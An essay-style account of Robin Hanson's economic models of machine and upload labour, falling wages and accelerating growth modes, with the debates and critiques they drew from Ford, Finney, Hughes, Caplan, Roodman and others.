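Eventually the rising wage meets the falling cost of a machine worker. From then on, if the wage is above (i + p)P, investors build more machine workers until it falls back to that level, which is the rental price of a computer. If computer prices halve every two years, wages do too, unless interest rates rise very quickly. A worker who earned $50,000 at the crossing point would earn less than $1,600 ten years later.

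Falling wages would not hurt an upload the way they would hurt a person, who needs food and housing. An upload's main living cost is the computer it runs on, and that cost falls in step with its pay. Hanson concluded that wages might well fall below what a human needs to survive.

### From sixteen years to eighteen months

The model also determines how fast the economy grows. Write g for the growth rate of output, a for that of general technology and n for that of the human population. With a constant interest rate, K grows as fast as output. Spending on computers does too, but each dollar buys more every year, so the quantity of computers grows at g + p. Before machine workers exist, this gives:

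g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + p), so g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines do the work, labour also grows at g + p, and human population growth no longer matters:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson chose α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with the population growing by 1.5% a year, technology improving by 1%, and computer prices halving every two years. Before the change, growth is (0.01 + 0.00375 + 0.00693) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards it is (0.01 + 0.0936) / 0.23, or 45%. The 45% is an instantaneous rate, which compounds to 57% over a year.

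The next table shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The last two rows use Hanson's equation but assume that computer prices fall more slowly than in the cases he considered.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months |
| Humans keep jobs with a share of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
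| Machines can do every job, and α, β and γ are all a fifth larger | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

In the last row, computer prices have stopped falling. Machines that could do any job would then give the economy about the same growth as in Hanson's starting case, which is still more than the 2.9% it would have with neither machine workers nor falling prices. Nearly all of the tenfold acceleration comes from applying the pace of the computer industry to the whole workforce. If that pace slowed, wages would fall more slowly too.

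Hanson called the model conservative. It assumes that general technology improves no faster when the economy booms, and that doubling every input yields less than double the output, since the exponents add up to only 0.77. Growth theorists more often assume that they add up to 1, in which case the denominator of the fraction is zero and steady growth is impossible. But the model also assumes that factories can produce any number of machine workers instantly, which is generous when output doubles every eighteen months. Hanson knew that the results looked too strange to believe, and defended them by pointing to sharp accelerations in the distant past, which he studied in a separate paper.

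### If some jobs stay human

The 27-month case matters more for workers than for growth. Hanson supposed that some customers would pay for the status of being served by a real person. If such jobs keep a constant share of the economy, human wages rise with total output instead of falling with computer prices. If the human share fell at once from 0.25 to 0.05, pay would drop by four-fifths. But at the new growth rate it would recover in about five and a half years, then keep doubling about every 28 months.

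Hanson was much less patient with this idea in email. When Bradbury suggested that campaigners might persuade the public to prefer services from real people, Hanson called it "crazy" and said that people "don't care that much" where goods come from. He is probably right about most purchases. But in his own model, wages would rise even if this preference covered only one-twentieth of the economy.

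### One job at a time

In the simple model, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. A more realistic version lines up all the jobs in order, from those where people have the smallest advantage over computers to those where they have the largest. Computers do the fraction b at the easy end and humans do the rest. The border is where the two cost the same, which gives:

M/H = r · b / (1 − b)

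Here M is computer labour, H is human labour and r is how many times more productive a human is than a computer at the border job.

In Hanson's model, every job complements all the others. Better car assembly makes car designers more valuable, so a computer that takes over one job raises pay for the others. Wages rise as long as humans still have plenty of jobs left. They also always equal what a computer earns multiplied by r, the human advantage over computers. If people are enormously better at the last few jobs, r can grow fast enough to keep wages rising forever. If the advantage is limited, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

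Hanson used this version to estimate how quickly the change might happen. If the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, M/H has to rise 27-fold for computers to go from a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters. Their larger share of the work accounts for a factor of three, which leaves nine. In four years, computers get four times cheaper and output per person, growing by 22% a year, rises 2.25-fold. Together these make nine, so the change takes four years. Much of that speed comes from assuming that a boom is already under way. With the 2.8% annual growth in output per person of Hanson's starting case, the same change would take about six years.

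Ten years after the first model, Hanson published a version without equations, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum. He described jobs as a landscape and machines as a rising sea. Where the shore is steep, each rise covers only a few more jobs and makes the remaining high ground more valuable. But if a wide plateau lies just above the water, a small rise floods it all. He expected such a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were simulated brains, because a simulated brain should be about as good as a person at nearly everything.

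### When growth feeds on itself

Doug Bailey, another member of the list, asked in October 1998 why the model took technological progress as given instead of letting growth produce it. Hanson replied that there was less agreement about how to model this, and that it was easier to get large changes in growth that way. The paper includes one example, in which technology and computers both improve with the total amount the economy has produced so far. Economists call this learning by doing. The growth rate becomes:

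g = αn / (1 − β − φ − γ / (1 − ψ))

where φ and ψ measure how strongly experience improves general technology and computers. To match the familiar doubling time of 16 years, Hanson set them to 0.23 and 0.89. He then moved a tiny part of the economy from humans to machines. When the human share falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 the bottom of the fraction is no longer positive, so there is no steady rate and growth keeps accelerating.

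This is the most dramatic result in the paper and the least convincing. With these numbers the denominator starts at only about 0.09, so almost any small change reduces it to zero. A real economy this sensitive should have exploded when computers took over a little office work. Hanson presented the example as a sign that his main results were cautious, but it is better evidence of how little anyone knew about what to put into such a model.

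Hanson did not develop it much further. He later recalled that economists had little interest in the subject and that colleagues had warned him that working on it would hurt his academic career, so he worked on other things until he had tenure.

### Would anyone buy the output?

In *Upload Economics* (2000), Billy Brown told the Extropians list that Hanson had considered only the supply of labour. Brown argued that uploads would also spend money, which would support wages. Hanson replied that if you include this effect fully "you still get the same result". In the growth model, people or machines buy everything the economy produces, and wages fall anyway. If the demand for lawyers doubles, someone copies enough lawyers to meet it, and the wage stays at the cost of making one more copy.

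Brown also doubted that copying would be cheap. He thought that with the technology of 2000, each copy would take a team of specialists weeks and cost millions of dollars. Hanson answered that scanning a brain would take a lot of work, but copying the resulting file would not. The copy still needs a computer to run on, though, and if that computer costs millions, copies wouldn't push wages down. Brown's point is a reason to expect wages to fall later, but not to expect them to hold up once the hardware is cheap.

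Nine years later Martin Ford, who ran a software company, objected to Hanson's argument. Ford had a book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, which argued that automation would destroy the mass market. In *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines*, he said that rapid growth was incompatible with collapsing wages, because workers are also consumers, and firms have no reason to invest if consumers can't buy. He also said that share prices would not soar and make up for lost wages, because the value of a share depends on future sales. Ford thought Hanson was assuming an asset bubble in which shares are valuable only because their owners will spend the gains.

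Hanson responded on Overcoming Bias, in *Take Both Econ, Tech Seriously*, that firms can make things for the rich instead of for the masses, and that if a smaller share of income goes to labour, a larger share must go to capital. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If wages fall to 10, the other 50 goes to the owners of the machines. If they spend it on yachts or on more machines, output can stay at 100 or grow. Ford argued in a separate comment that only what people buy for themselves counts as final consumption, so steel sold to a car maker adds nothing to national output until someone buys the car. That is true of steel, but new machinery counts as investment, which is part of national output.

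Ford's reply was better than his original objection. In *Why I Think Robin Hanson is Wrong about "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence"*, Ford (2009) took Hanson's own figure of four years for machines to go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% and described how that might unfold. Unemployment passes 15% and then 20%. Homeowners who expect to lose their jobs stop paying their mortgages and hoard the money, banks fail, and firms cut investment because nobody is buying. Hanson agreed that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive but denied that production had to fall. Ford pointed out that production had fallen in the recession then under way.

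Hanson is right about where the income goes in the long run. But his model can't show what happens before then, because he assumes that people invest everything they don't consume. Owners who hoard cash could cause a deep slump even if the machines could produce more than ever. Ford gives no reason why such a slump should be permanent.

### The lives of the copies

Hal Finney, who had commented on drafts of the 1994 paper, worried about the uploads themselves. Hanson had argued that falling income per copy was no loss to the uploads, since they chose to have many poorer copies, just as parents choose the expense of children. Finney replied that each upload's choice lowers the wages of all the others. They might all prefer a thousand copies earning $1 million each to a million copies earning $1,000 each. Yet each could have good reason to make another copy or two, and together these choices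 would produce the larger, poorer population.

Hanson said this was what economists call a pecuniary externality, an effect that works only through prices. A better product hurts its competitors, but its customers gain at least as much. He added that the usual argument against having more children depends on the ethical rule that we should maximize wealth per person, however few people are left. In a message of 17 July 2000, he argued that competition creates losers, but the winners gain more than the losers lose, so some set of transfers would leave everyone better off. He admitted that governments usually don't arrange such transfers.

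Finney had also asked what would happen if uploads counted equally with humans when wealth was shared out. Hanson answered only that some redistribution existed that would benefit every creature. But in the 45% case of his growth model, the number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, so output per head, counting humans and machines together, halves every two years. With equal shares, everyone's income would fall at that rate. Humans get rich in the model only if they own far more of its wealth than the machines do.

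Money is also a poor measure of how the copies live, because their costs fall too. The economist Bryan Caplan later complained on Econlib that Hanson greatly overstated the quality of such lives. Hanson's view depends heavily on his ethics. In a 2006 debate, he said that creating a life worth living is good in itself, and that he had never been repelled by what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small and very happy one. Anyone who rejects this claim would see little achievement in adding a million copies at the lowest acceptable wage.

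### Who owns the machines

Readers disagreed about whether Hanson was predicting wealth or poverty. Ford called his conclusions "very optimistic", while a 2011 post on Econlib treated them as a warning that owners would have much and workers little. Both readings are fair. Hanson wrote that income per human could rise rapidly if humans kept a constant fraction of the world's capital. In the 45% case, a family that started with $10,000 and kept its share of world capital would have about $900,000 after ten years, but a family that started with no capital would still have none and would have lost its wages.

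When Joe Jenkins asked why the model assumed that the machines were slaves, Hanson said that it didn't, and that the results were the same either way. A machine worker's wage is just enough to pay for its hardware, so the money goes to whoever financed the hardware, whether as the machine's owner or its lender. Mike Lorrey argued that if the machines were slaves, humanity as a whole would live like an aristocracy, and Hanson saw no conflict with his results. But Lorrey's phrase "humanity as a whole" leaves open which humans would benefit.

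Caplan did much the same in May 2011 when, after a long conversation with Hanson, he summed up their shared view on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that population growth makes the world richer, while Thomas Malthus had argued that it uses up every gain. Caplan reasoned that robots would have only their wages, but humans would also own land, capital and the robots. His readers immediately asked who would own the robots. One pointed out that land rents would rise enormously, so people without land might not be able to pay for a place to live. Caplan's slogan describes the average human, whose income could rise even if most people starved.

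Hanson's longest argument about this was an email debate in the spring of 2006 with James Hughes, who had described Hanson's scenario in a book as a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income for everyone, and laws that limited copying and gave uploads time of their own. He thought Hanson accepted taxes only grudgingly, to keep the peace. Hanson denied being a libertarian. He said economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is easiest to analyse, and that his silence about other policies did not mean he opposed them.

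Hanson also repeatedly asked whom Hughes wanted to tax. A family of a million copies might be the richest in the world while each member earned less than anyone else. Humans would have far higher incomes than uploads, but an upload could live on a dollar a year, while some humans couldn't afford food. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", however many copies there were. That principle is clear, but a tax office would still have to decide whether to count the family or its members. Hughes conceded that this was a serious problem and suggested a parliament with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

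Hanson had the better argument on minimum wages. If running an upload costs $1 a year and the law sets the minimum wage at $100 a year, an upload who needs 10,000 employees can pay $1 million a year, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000. The copies won't complain, so the authorities would have to inspect every computer in the world that could run one. Hanson guessed that no government could raise wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, or $10 a year in this example. Hughes agreed that enforcement would need global governance, but took that as a reason to build it.

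A basic income paid to humans avoids most of these difficulties, because it requires only a tax on extraordinarily fast-growing capital, and nobody has to find hidden copies or set their pay. Hanson had already proposed something similar in his 1994 paper, which suggested that governments tax uploads and pay the people who lost out. Many technologists were more hostile to the idea than he was. After the writer Marshall Brain raised the subject at the 2008 Singularity Summit, Hughes complained in *Libertopian Doublethink on the Singularity* (2008) that speakers there could safely predict paradise or extinction, but anyone who suggested social policies for people displaced by robots got called a socialist.

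## Could the whole economy speed up? Hanson's growth estimates, 1998 to 2008

In Hanson's wage model, growth takes off because machines do the work. In the same year, he also made two estimates of how fast the economy might grow that didn't assume any particular machine. A model of investment pointed to an acceleration in about 2150, while a study of long-run economic history suggested that a far greater one might come within 50 years.

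### The return investors would demand

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner*, defined a singularity as a period of extremely rapid growth and asked what a technology would have to do to cause one. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, and many enthusiasts thought the economy might soon match it. Hanson's answer was that growth needs capital, which for him included skills as well as machines, and that people set capital aside only if the return is high enough. In his model they require a return of

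r = p + a·g

Here r is the real rate of return and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The discount rate p, about 3% a year, measures how much people prefer having something now to later. The last term is the extra return people demand if they expect to be richer later. Its size also depends on a, their aversion to risk. Hanson set a to 1, which means an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich.

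He argued that natural selection would have given people roughly these preferences. A child shares half of a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for the child, a generation later, about half as much as resources now. At 3% a year, a value halves in 23 years. If evolution fixed these numbers, new technology won't change them much, and the equation should still hold in a very different economy.

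If consumption per person doubled every two weeks, g would be about 1,800% a year, and r would have to be slightly higher. Investors fund the best projects first and continue until the next one barely pays r, so even the worst funded project would have to double its investors' money about every two weeks. A technology that greatly raised returns on only a few projects would not be enough to sustain growth this fast.

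Hanson also explained why spectacular projects add less to growth than people expect. Hardly anyone owns the right to a project years in advance. Suppose a new kind of car would earn the market return of 5% a year if built today, but 40% if every company waited a decade for better parts. A company that waits will lose the market to one that doesn't, so somebody starts as soon as the project earns the market return, and competition eliminates the extra return. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose control of PC operating systems gave it very attractive investments. Its rivals had also foreseen those investments, so they had all spent more competing for that control.

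Hanson's other reason for doubt was bottlenecks. Nearly all production needs many inputs at once, including land, energy, specialised workers and official permission, so making one of them very cheap improves the final product only a little. Hanson wrote that if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would barely change at first, because most of the price covers delivery. Computers were getting cheaper quickly, but training people who understood both computers and a particular trade was not. He concluded that a single new technology was unlikely to cause very fast growth quickly, although all new technologies together might do so over many decades.

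### How Hanson got to 2150

To put a date on this, Hanson needed two more equations:

r = i·A

g + n = s·A

A is the total return on capital, and i is the fraction of it that the investor keeps. The rest goes to other people, such as competitors who copy an invention. The fraction of capital that goes into making more capital is s, and n is population growth. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

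s/i = (g + n) / r

In 1995, consumption per person was growing by 2.0% a year and population by 1.4%. The return is therefore 3% + 1 × 2% = 5%, and s/i, which Hanson called the savings fraction, is 3.4 / 5, or 68%. He assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors keep half of what their projects produce, which makes the total return 10% and actual savings 34%.

Hanson's estimates of the savings fraction for earlier years were 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825 and 50% in 1905. Since 1825 it had risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, the remaining 32 points would take 160 years, and the fraction would reach 100% in 2155. Hanson put the date "near the year 2150".

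The reason 100% matters becomes clear from solving the equations for growth. With a = 1 and x for the savings fraction:

g = (p·x − n) / (1 − x)

As x approaches 1, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and growth has no limit, provided that population grows by less than 3% a year. (The formula printed in the paper gives g + n instead of g, but this doesn't affect the date.) Extending Hanson's straight line produces these figures:

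| Year | Savings fraction | Growth per person | Return investors require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 68% | 2% | 5% |
| 2055 | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| 2105 | 90% | 13% | 16% |
| 2130 | 95% | 29% | 32% |
| 2155 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The date depends entirely on the assumption that the savings fraction rises in a straight line. Nothing in the model makes it rise by the same amount every year, and the rise might well slow as the fraction nears its limit of 100%. Between 1905 and 1995 the gap to 100% shrank from 50 points to 32. If it kept shrinking by that proportion every 90 years, growth per person would be only about 9% in 2175 and would never become infinite. The early data are also thin, since the figures for 1750 cover two countries and Hanson warned that one of those figures was very crude.

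World population growth had fallen to about 1% a year by 2020, when the economist David Roodman returned to the subject in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. If consumption per person still grows by 2%, Hanson's formula gives a savings fraction of 60%, which is further from 100% than it was in 1995.

Hanson listed what explosive growth would require. Investments must on average benefit people who didn't invest in them, savings must end up close to the fraction i, and the worst project anyone funds must have an enormous return. He admitted that not knowing i was a problem. He wrote that anyone who claimed a particular technology would meet these conditions should explain why in standard economic terms.

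Ten years later he attempted this himself in IEEE Spectrum. He argued that farming, mining, energy, transport, communications and construction were each only a small percentage of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology would only cut the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. But wages were about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and much of the rest was an indirect cost of labour. Human time was the one bottleneck in every industry, so a machine that replaced it could raise the return on nearly every project. Hanson had used the bottleneck argument against other technologies in 1998, and it was now his main argument for machines that could replace human labour.

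### Two million years of growth

In June 1998, the month his investment paper appeared, Hanson (1998) gave the Extropians list a much earlier date in *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He wrote that economic history looked like a series of growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubles at roughly steady intervals. If the pattern continued, a faster mode might begin within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

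Hanson set out the argument in a paper he wrote that September and revised repeatedly in 2000. When he announced the March revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself* (Hanson, 2000), he told the list that he now "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century. He still used "singularity" to mean a sudden rise in economic growth.

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) relies on estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. There are no records of output for dates such as 5000 BC, so De Long started from population estimates. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, population had grown faster where people were better off. De Long assumed that this relation also held in the distant past and used it to estimate income per person. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates of about ten thousand people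 two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC, which gave him 54 data points. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over such a long period.

Hanson first tried adding several exponential curves together, each with its own starting size and doubling time. A slow curve can be the largest at first, but a faster one eventually overtakes it, and the total then grows at the faster rate. He chose the sizes and doubling times that brought the total closest to the data, measuring errors in logarithms so that being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in 5000 BC and in 1990. He needed four curves, including one that doubled every 58 years and had no obvious meaning. He thought it was there only because the Industrial Revolution had been too gradual for a simple sum to match.

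So he tried a different way of combining an old economy x with a new one y:

C = (x^k + y^k)^(1/k)

When k is 1, this is ordinary addition. When k is very large, C is whichever of the two is larger, so the change between them is sudden. When k is close to zero, the change is very slow. Hanson interpreted a large k as a sign that the new way of living replaced the old one, and a small k as a sign that they helped each other. The best-fitting k was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, since the two had competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

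| Mode | Doubling time in the sum of four curves | Largest from | Doubling time in the blend of three | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the blend, though the last row looks odd. Hal Finney, reading the March version, at first thought the crossover date was a typo, and asked whether farming could still be larger than industry. Hanson answered in the paper that much of the modern economy outside farming must also belong to the "old" mode. Finney also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, because for most of the century the stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double.

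Such a short doubling time can fit the data because the formula uses a weighted average of the old and new growth rates, and a small k gives the smaller sector a lot of weight. When the new economy is a thousandth the size of the old one, it already has about a third of the weight. With Hanson's numbers, the combined economy's doubling time is about 62 years in 1800, 27 years in 1900 and 14 years in 2000. Growth is still approaching the 6.3-year limit, which nobody has observed.

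### The next mode

Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from one another. The economy doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. As a third, older comparison, he used the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals first became common. The hunting economy doubled about 150 times as fast.

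Dividing 6.3 years by these three factors gives 1.3, 2.3 and 2.1 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". But the precision comes from using the blend. The sum of four curves has smaller steps, and the same method gives estimates from about three weeks to four years.

The dates are much less precise. In the blend, industry had already doubled world output more times than hunting or farming had. If it had lasted only as many doublings as one of them, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for 16 doublings, like the growth of brains, the date would be 2072. Counting the doublings slightly differently gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, and the sum of four curves gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Hanson settled for "within the next century".

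Hanson illustrated how sudden the change to a new growth mode might be with a scenario in which the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, the economy in this scenario has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

He repeated the forecast in several forms:

| Date | Doubling time of the next mode | When |
|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
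| March to May 2000 | Weeks | Within a century |
| December 2000 | Days, or "roughly two weeks or less" | Within a century |
| June 2008 | A week to a month | Around 2075 |

The stated level of confidence also changed. In April 2000 Hanson described the result as a "fantastic and radical prediction". In the abstract of the December version, he wrote only that the data "weakly" suggest it. The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum opened with the claim that he expected a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson complained on his blog that this was too bold, because in the last draft he sent to the magazine he had written that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

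The article's arithmetic is also wrong as printed. In the article, the economy doubles about every 15 years and a new mode would be 60 to 250 times as fast, so output would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". Fifteen years divided by 250 is 22 days, and divided by 60 it is three months, so the range should be about three weeks to three months.

Hanson most likely mixed his two fits. Dividing the blend's 6.3 years by 250 and by 60 gives 9 and 38 days, close to the printed range. The date of 2075 has the same problem. Hanson counts ten doublings of the industrial economy so far and compares them with 16 for brains. Six more doublings at 15 years each would end in 2098, but in the blend, where growth keeps speeding up, they end at about 2075. Readers could not have noticed this, because Hanson never mentions a doubling time of six years in the article. The economist Arnold Kling (2008)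 quoted the range without comment. When a reader asked what it meant, he replied that the world would produce twice as much real stuff every month.

### How much the pattern can support

Hanson had at most three transitions to work with, and one of them involves comparing the size of brains with the size of an economy. His estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a transition. In the March 2000 version, which still used De Long's older population figures, the preferred fit divided the hunting era into two modes, the second only about ten times as fast as the first. If the next transition were that small, the economy would double every seven months rather than every two weeks.

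Hanson tested his method by fitting both versions to data that stopped in 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The blend predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the crossover to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the method was better at predicting growth rates than timing. The sum of curves did well at projecting a growth mode that was already well under way in 1900, but Hanson's forecast concerns a mode that hasn't begun.

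A harder test is to imagine someone using the method in 1700, with Hanson's later figures for brains, hunting and farming. The two earlier transitions would imply that the next economy doubles every four to six years. That is reasonably close to the actual doubling time of 15 years, given that the economy then took centuries to double. But the predicted date would have been far too late. If farming had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, industry would have overtaken it around the year 3200.

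The years since 2000 provide another test, and Hanson's preferred version does badly. With his numbers, the blend implies that world output should have doubled again in about 13 years. According to Roodman, it took about 19, from 2000 to 2019.

Part of that gap comes from how De Long measured output. Most of what people buy today did not exist in 1800, and ordinary statistics miss much of the benefit of new kinds of goods. De Long (1998) therefore multiplied growth since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. Finney was alarmed to find such a subjective adjustment in the data. The factor of four amounts to two additional doublings in 200 years. Adding growth at that pace to the period after 2000 reduces the observed doubling time to about 16 years, still longer than 13.

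The prehistoric figures are even less reliable. Roodman found that the estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC seems to contain an arithmetic error. Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, had multiplied an inhabited area of 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre, which gives 9.65 million. When Roodman contacted him, Weiss readily assumed that there was a mistake. If 9.65 million were right, the population would have been larger then than the four million or so Hanson counted at the start of farming, and hunters could not have been a single, steadily growing mode. Roodman also pointed out that the figure for two million years ago came from genetic evidence about our direct ancestors, who may have been only some of the people alive at the time.

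De Long's method of estimating income also has problems. He took a relation from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when incomes were rising above subsistence, and applied it to millennia when most people lived near subsistence. The historian Angus Maddison later published separate estimates for some of those dates. De Long estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453.

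These series are hard to check. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world output, De Long's and Maddison's. Both depend heavily on the same population estimates for the period before 1500, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

Hanson later looked for support in archaeology. In the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he reasoned that if hunting was one long growth mode, there should have been no sudden change in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, although many researchers had thought there was one. He cited new finds that suggested slower change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. A reader replied that he should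 announce his tests before seeing the data. The finds also do little to establish separate modes, because someone who thought growth had been speeding up all along would also expect slow change.

### Separate modes or one long acceleration

The main alternative to Hanson's view is that growth speeds up continuously. A larger population has more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports a larger population. If this feedback has operated throughout history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are only the periods when the acceleration was easiest to notice.

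In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But births per woman fell by half between the early 1950s and the late 2010s. Hanson fitted a similar curve to his data. It reached infinity in 2004, and its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for his own models.

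The comparison favoured Hanson's models, which had eight adjustable numbers each. Roodman objected that Hanson never described the random part of history, so nobody could calculate how likely the data were under each model. Without that calculation, a closer fit may only mean the curve is more flexible.

Roodman's own model, which he finished in June 2020 and posted on the arXiv preprint server in May 2026, was an attempt to do this properly. Leaving aside a small term for depreciation, its core is

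growth rate = s·Y^B + random shocks

Y is world output, and here s is a constant that measures investment. Growth is exponential on average if B is zero, but a larger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Shocks affect later growth, so a plague or a war can delay it. Using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman calculated that B is about 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

With this value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. The last doubling took 19 years, so the next ones would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, and so on. As in Solomonoff's equation, these future doubling times add up to a finite total, about 41 years, which would put infinite output at about 2060. Roodman's median date is earlier, 2047, because his model calculates growth from the size of the economy, and by that calculation today's economy should already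 be growing faster than it is.

Other choices of data moved the median to between 2041 and 2060. When Roodman stopped the data in 2000, the median was 2031, and with De Long's figures it was 2022. He did not believe output would become infinite. In one variant of his model, the economy instead uses up its natural resources and collapses. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

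Roodman's statistics also show where his model of continuous acceleration fits poorly. After fitting the model to data up to 1700, he found only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it was in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also high relative to the model. Since 1960, growth has fallen increasingly short of what the model implies. Random shocks should not produce such long runs of errors in the same direction, and Roodman accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, as Hanson thought.

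The slowdown is the strongest evidence against continuous acceleration. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favours that view, listed the doubling times of the world economy in *Hyperbolic growth*, using De Long's figures without the adjustment for new goods. Starting from the year 0, successive doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Doublings after that took 20 years or more. Christiano still thought that "the smart money" was on acceleration resuming, and expected the economy to double every few years at some point in the next 20 to 80 years. One reader concluded instead that the fastest growth in history might already be over, because output had doubled three times since 1965 while the growth rate fell by almost half, which seemed never to have happened before.

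Ben Garfinkel questioned both patterns in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the growth rate had not risen in proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1). If there was no such law, he thought growth within each era had most likely been irregular, with a rough upper limit, rather than cleanly exponential. Roodman replied that an economy with any B above zero still heads for infinity, so rejecting a B of 1 does not settle the matter. He also noted that nobody had found a simple set of equations that would produce growth in episodes.

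Another participant described how separate growth modes could arise without any sudden invention. Total food is what people find plus what they grow. If farming expands faster than foraging, total food grows faster once farming supplies a large share of it, even if farming's own growth rate stays the same. Similarly, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth by the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points one or two years later.

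Hanson's view was similar, and he looked for activities that had grown at the new speed before the whole economy did. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. The obvious candidate for the next mode was computer hardware, which by his account doubled every one to two years. He mentioned nothing that was already doubling every two weeks. If hardware came to dominate the economy as industry had, output would double about as fast as hardware did, roughly matching the 18-month doubling time in his wage model.

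Which view is right may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the economy could speed up enormously this century. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's pattern kept repeating, the growth mode after next could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds, which is practically a singularity again. Holden Karnofsky had relied on Roodman's projection in a series of essays, and in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he considered what would change if Hanson were right instead. He saw no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but he thought Hanson's extrapolation was a reasonable best guess if they did. He thought his own conclusions would still hold if Hanson were right, though with somewhat weaker support.

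Some economists doubt that growth is exponential. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive*, reached the same result with other statistical methods and found that professional forecasts also fit the pattern. Under this pattern, the percentage growth of productivity slowly falls. Philippon's model does allow for breaks in the distant past, when the yearly amount changed, somewhat like Hanson's changes of mode.

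The two main views imply different growth patterns before a takeoff. If growth accelerates continuously, it should already be rising, and every further decade of 3% growth is evidence against that view. If growth instead moves through separate modes, as Hanson argues, it can stay ordinary until a few years before the change, so ordinary growth is hardly evidence against him. This makes his forecast very hard to refute. One reader of his blog complained that if growth surged in 2130, Hanson would be right, but most of the people who had read the prediction would be dead.

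## The Extropians debate on the speed of change, September 1998

In June 1998 Hanson had forecast that the economy might one day double in as little as a month. Vinge had gone much further in his 1993 essay, where he imagined the world transformed a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman intelligence appeared.

Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that nobody examined any one idea for long, so he asked 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Hanson was the only economist among them. Good, Drexler and Moravec were also asked but sent nothing. Vinge answered the comments, and anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998.

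### A few years or a billion

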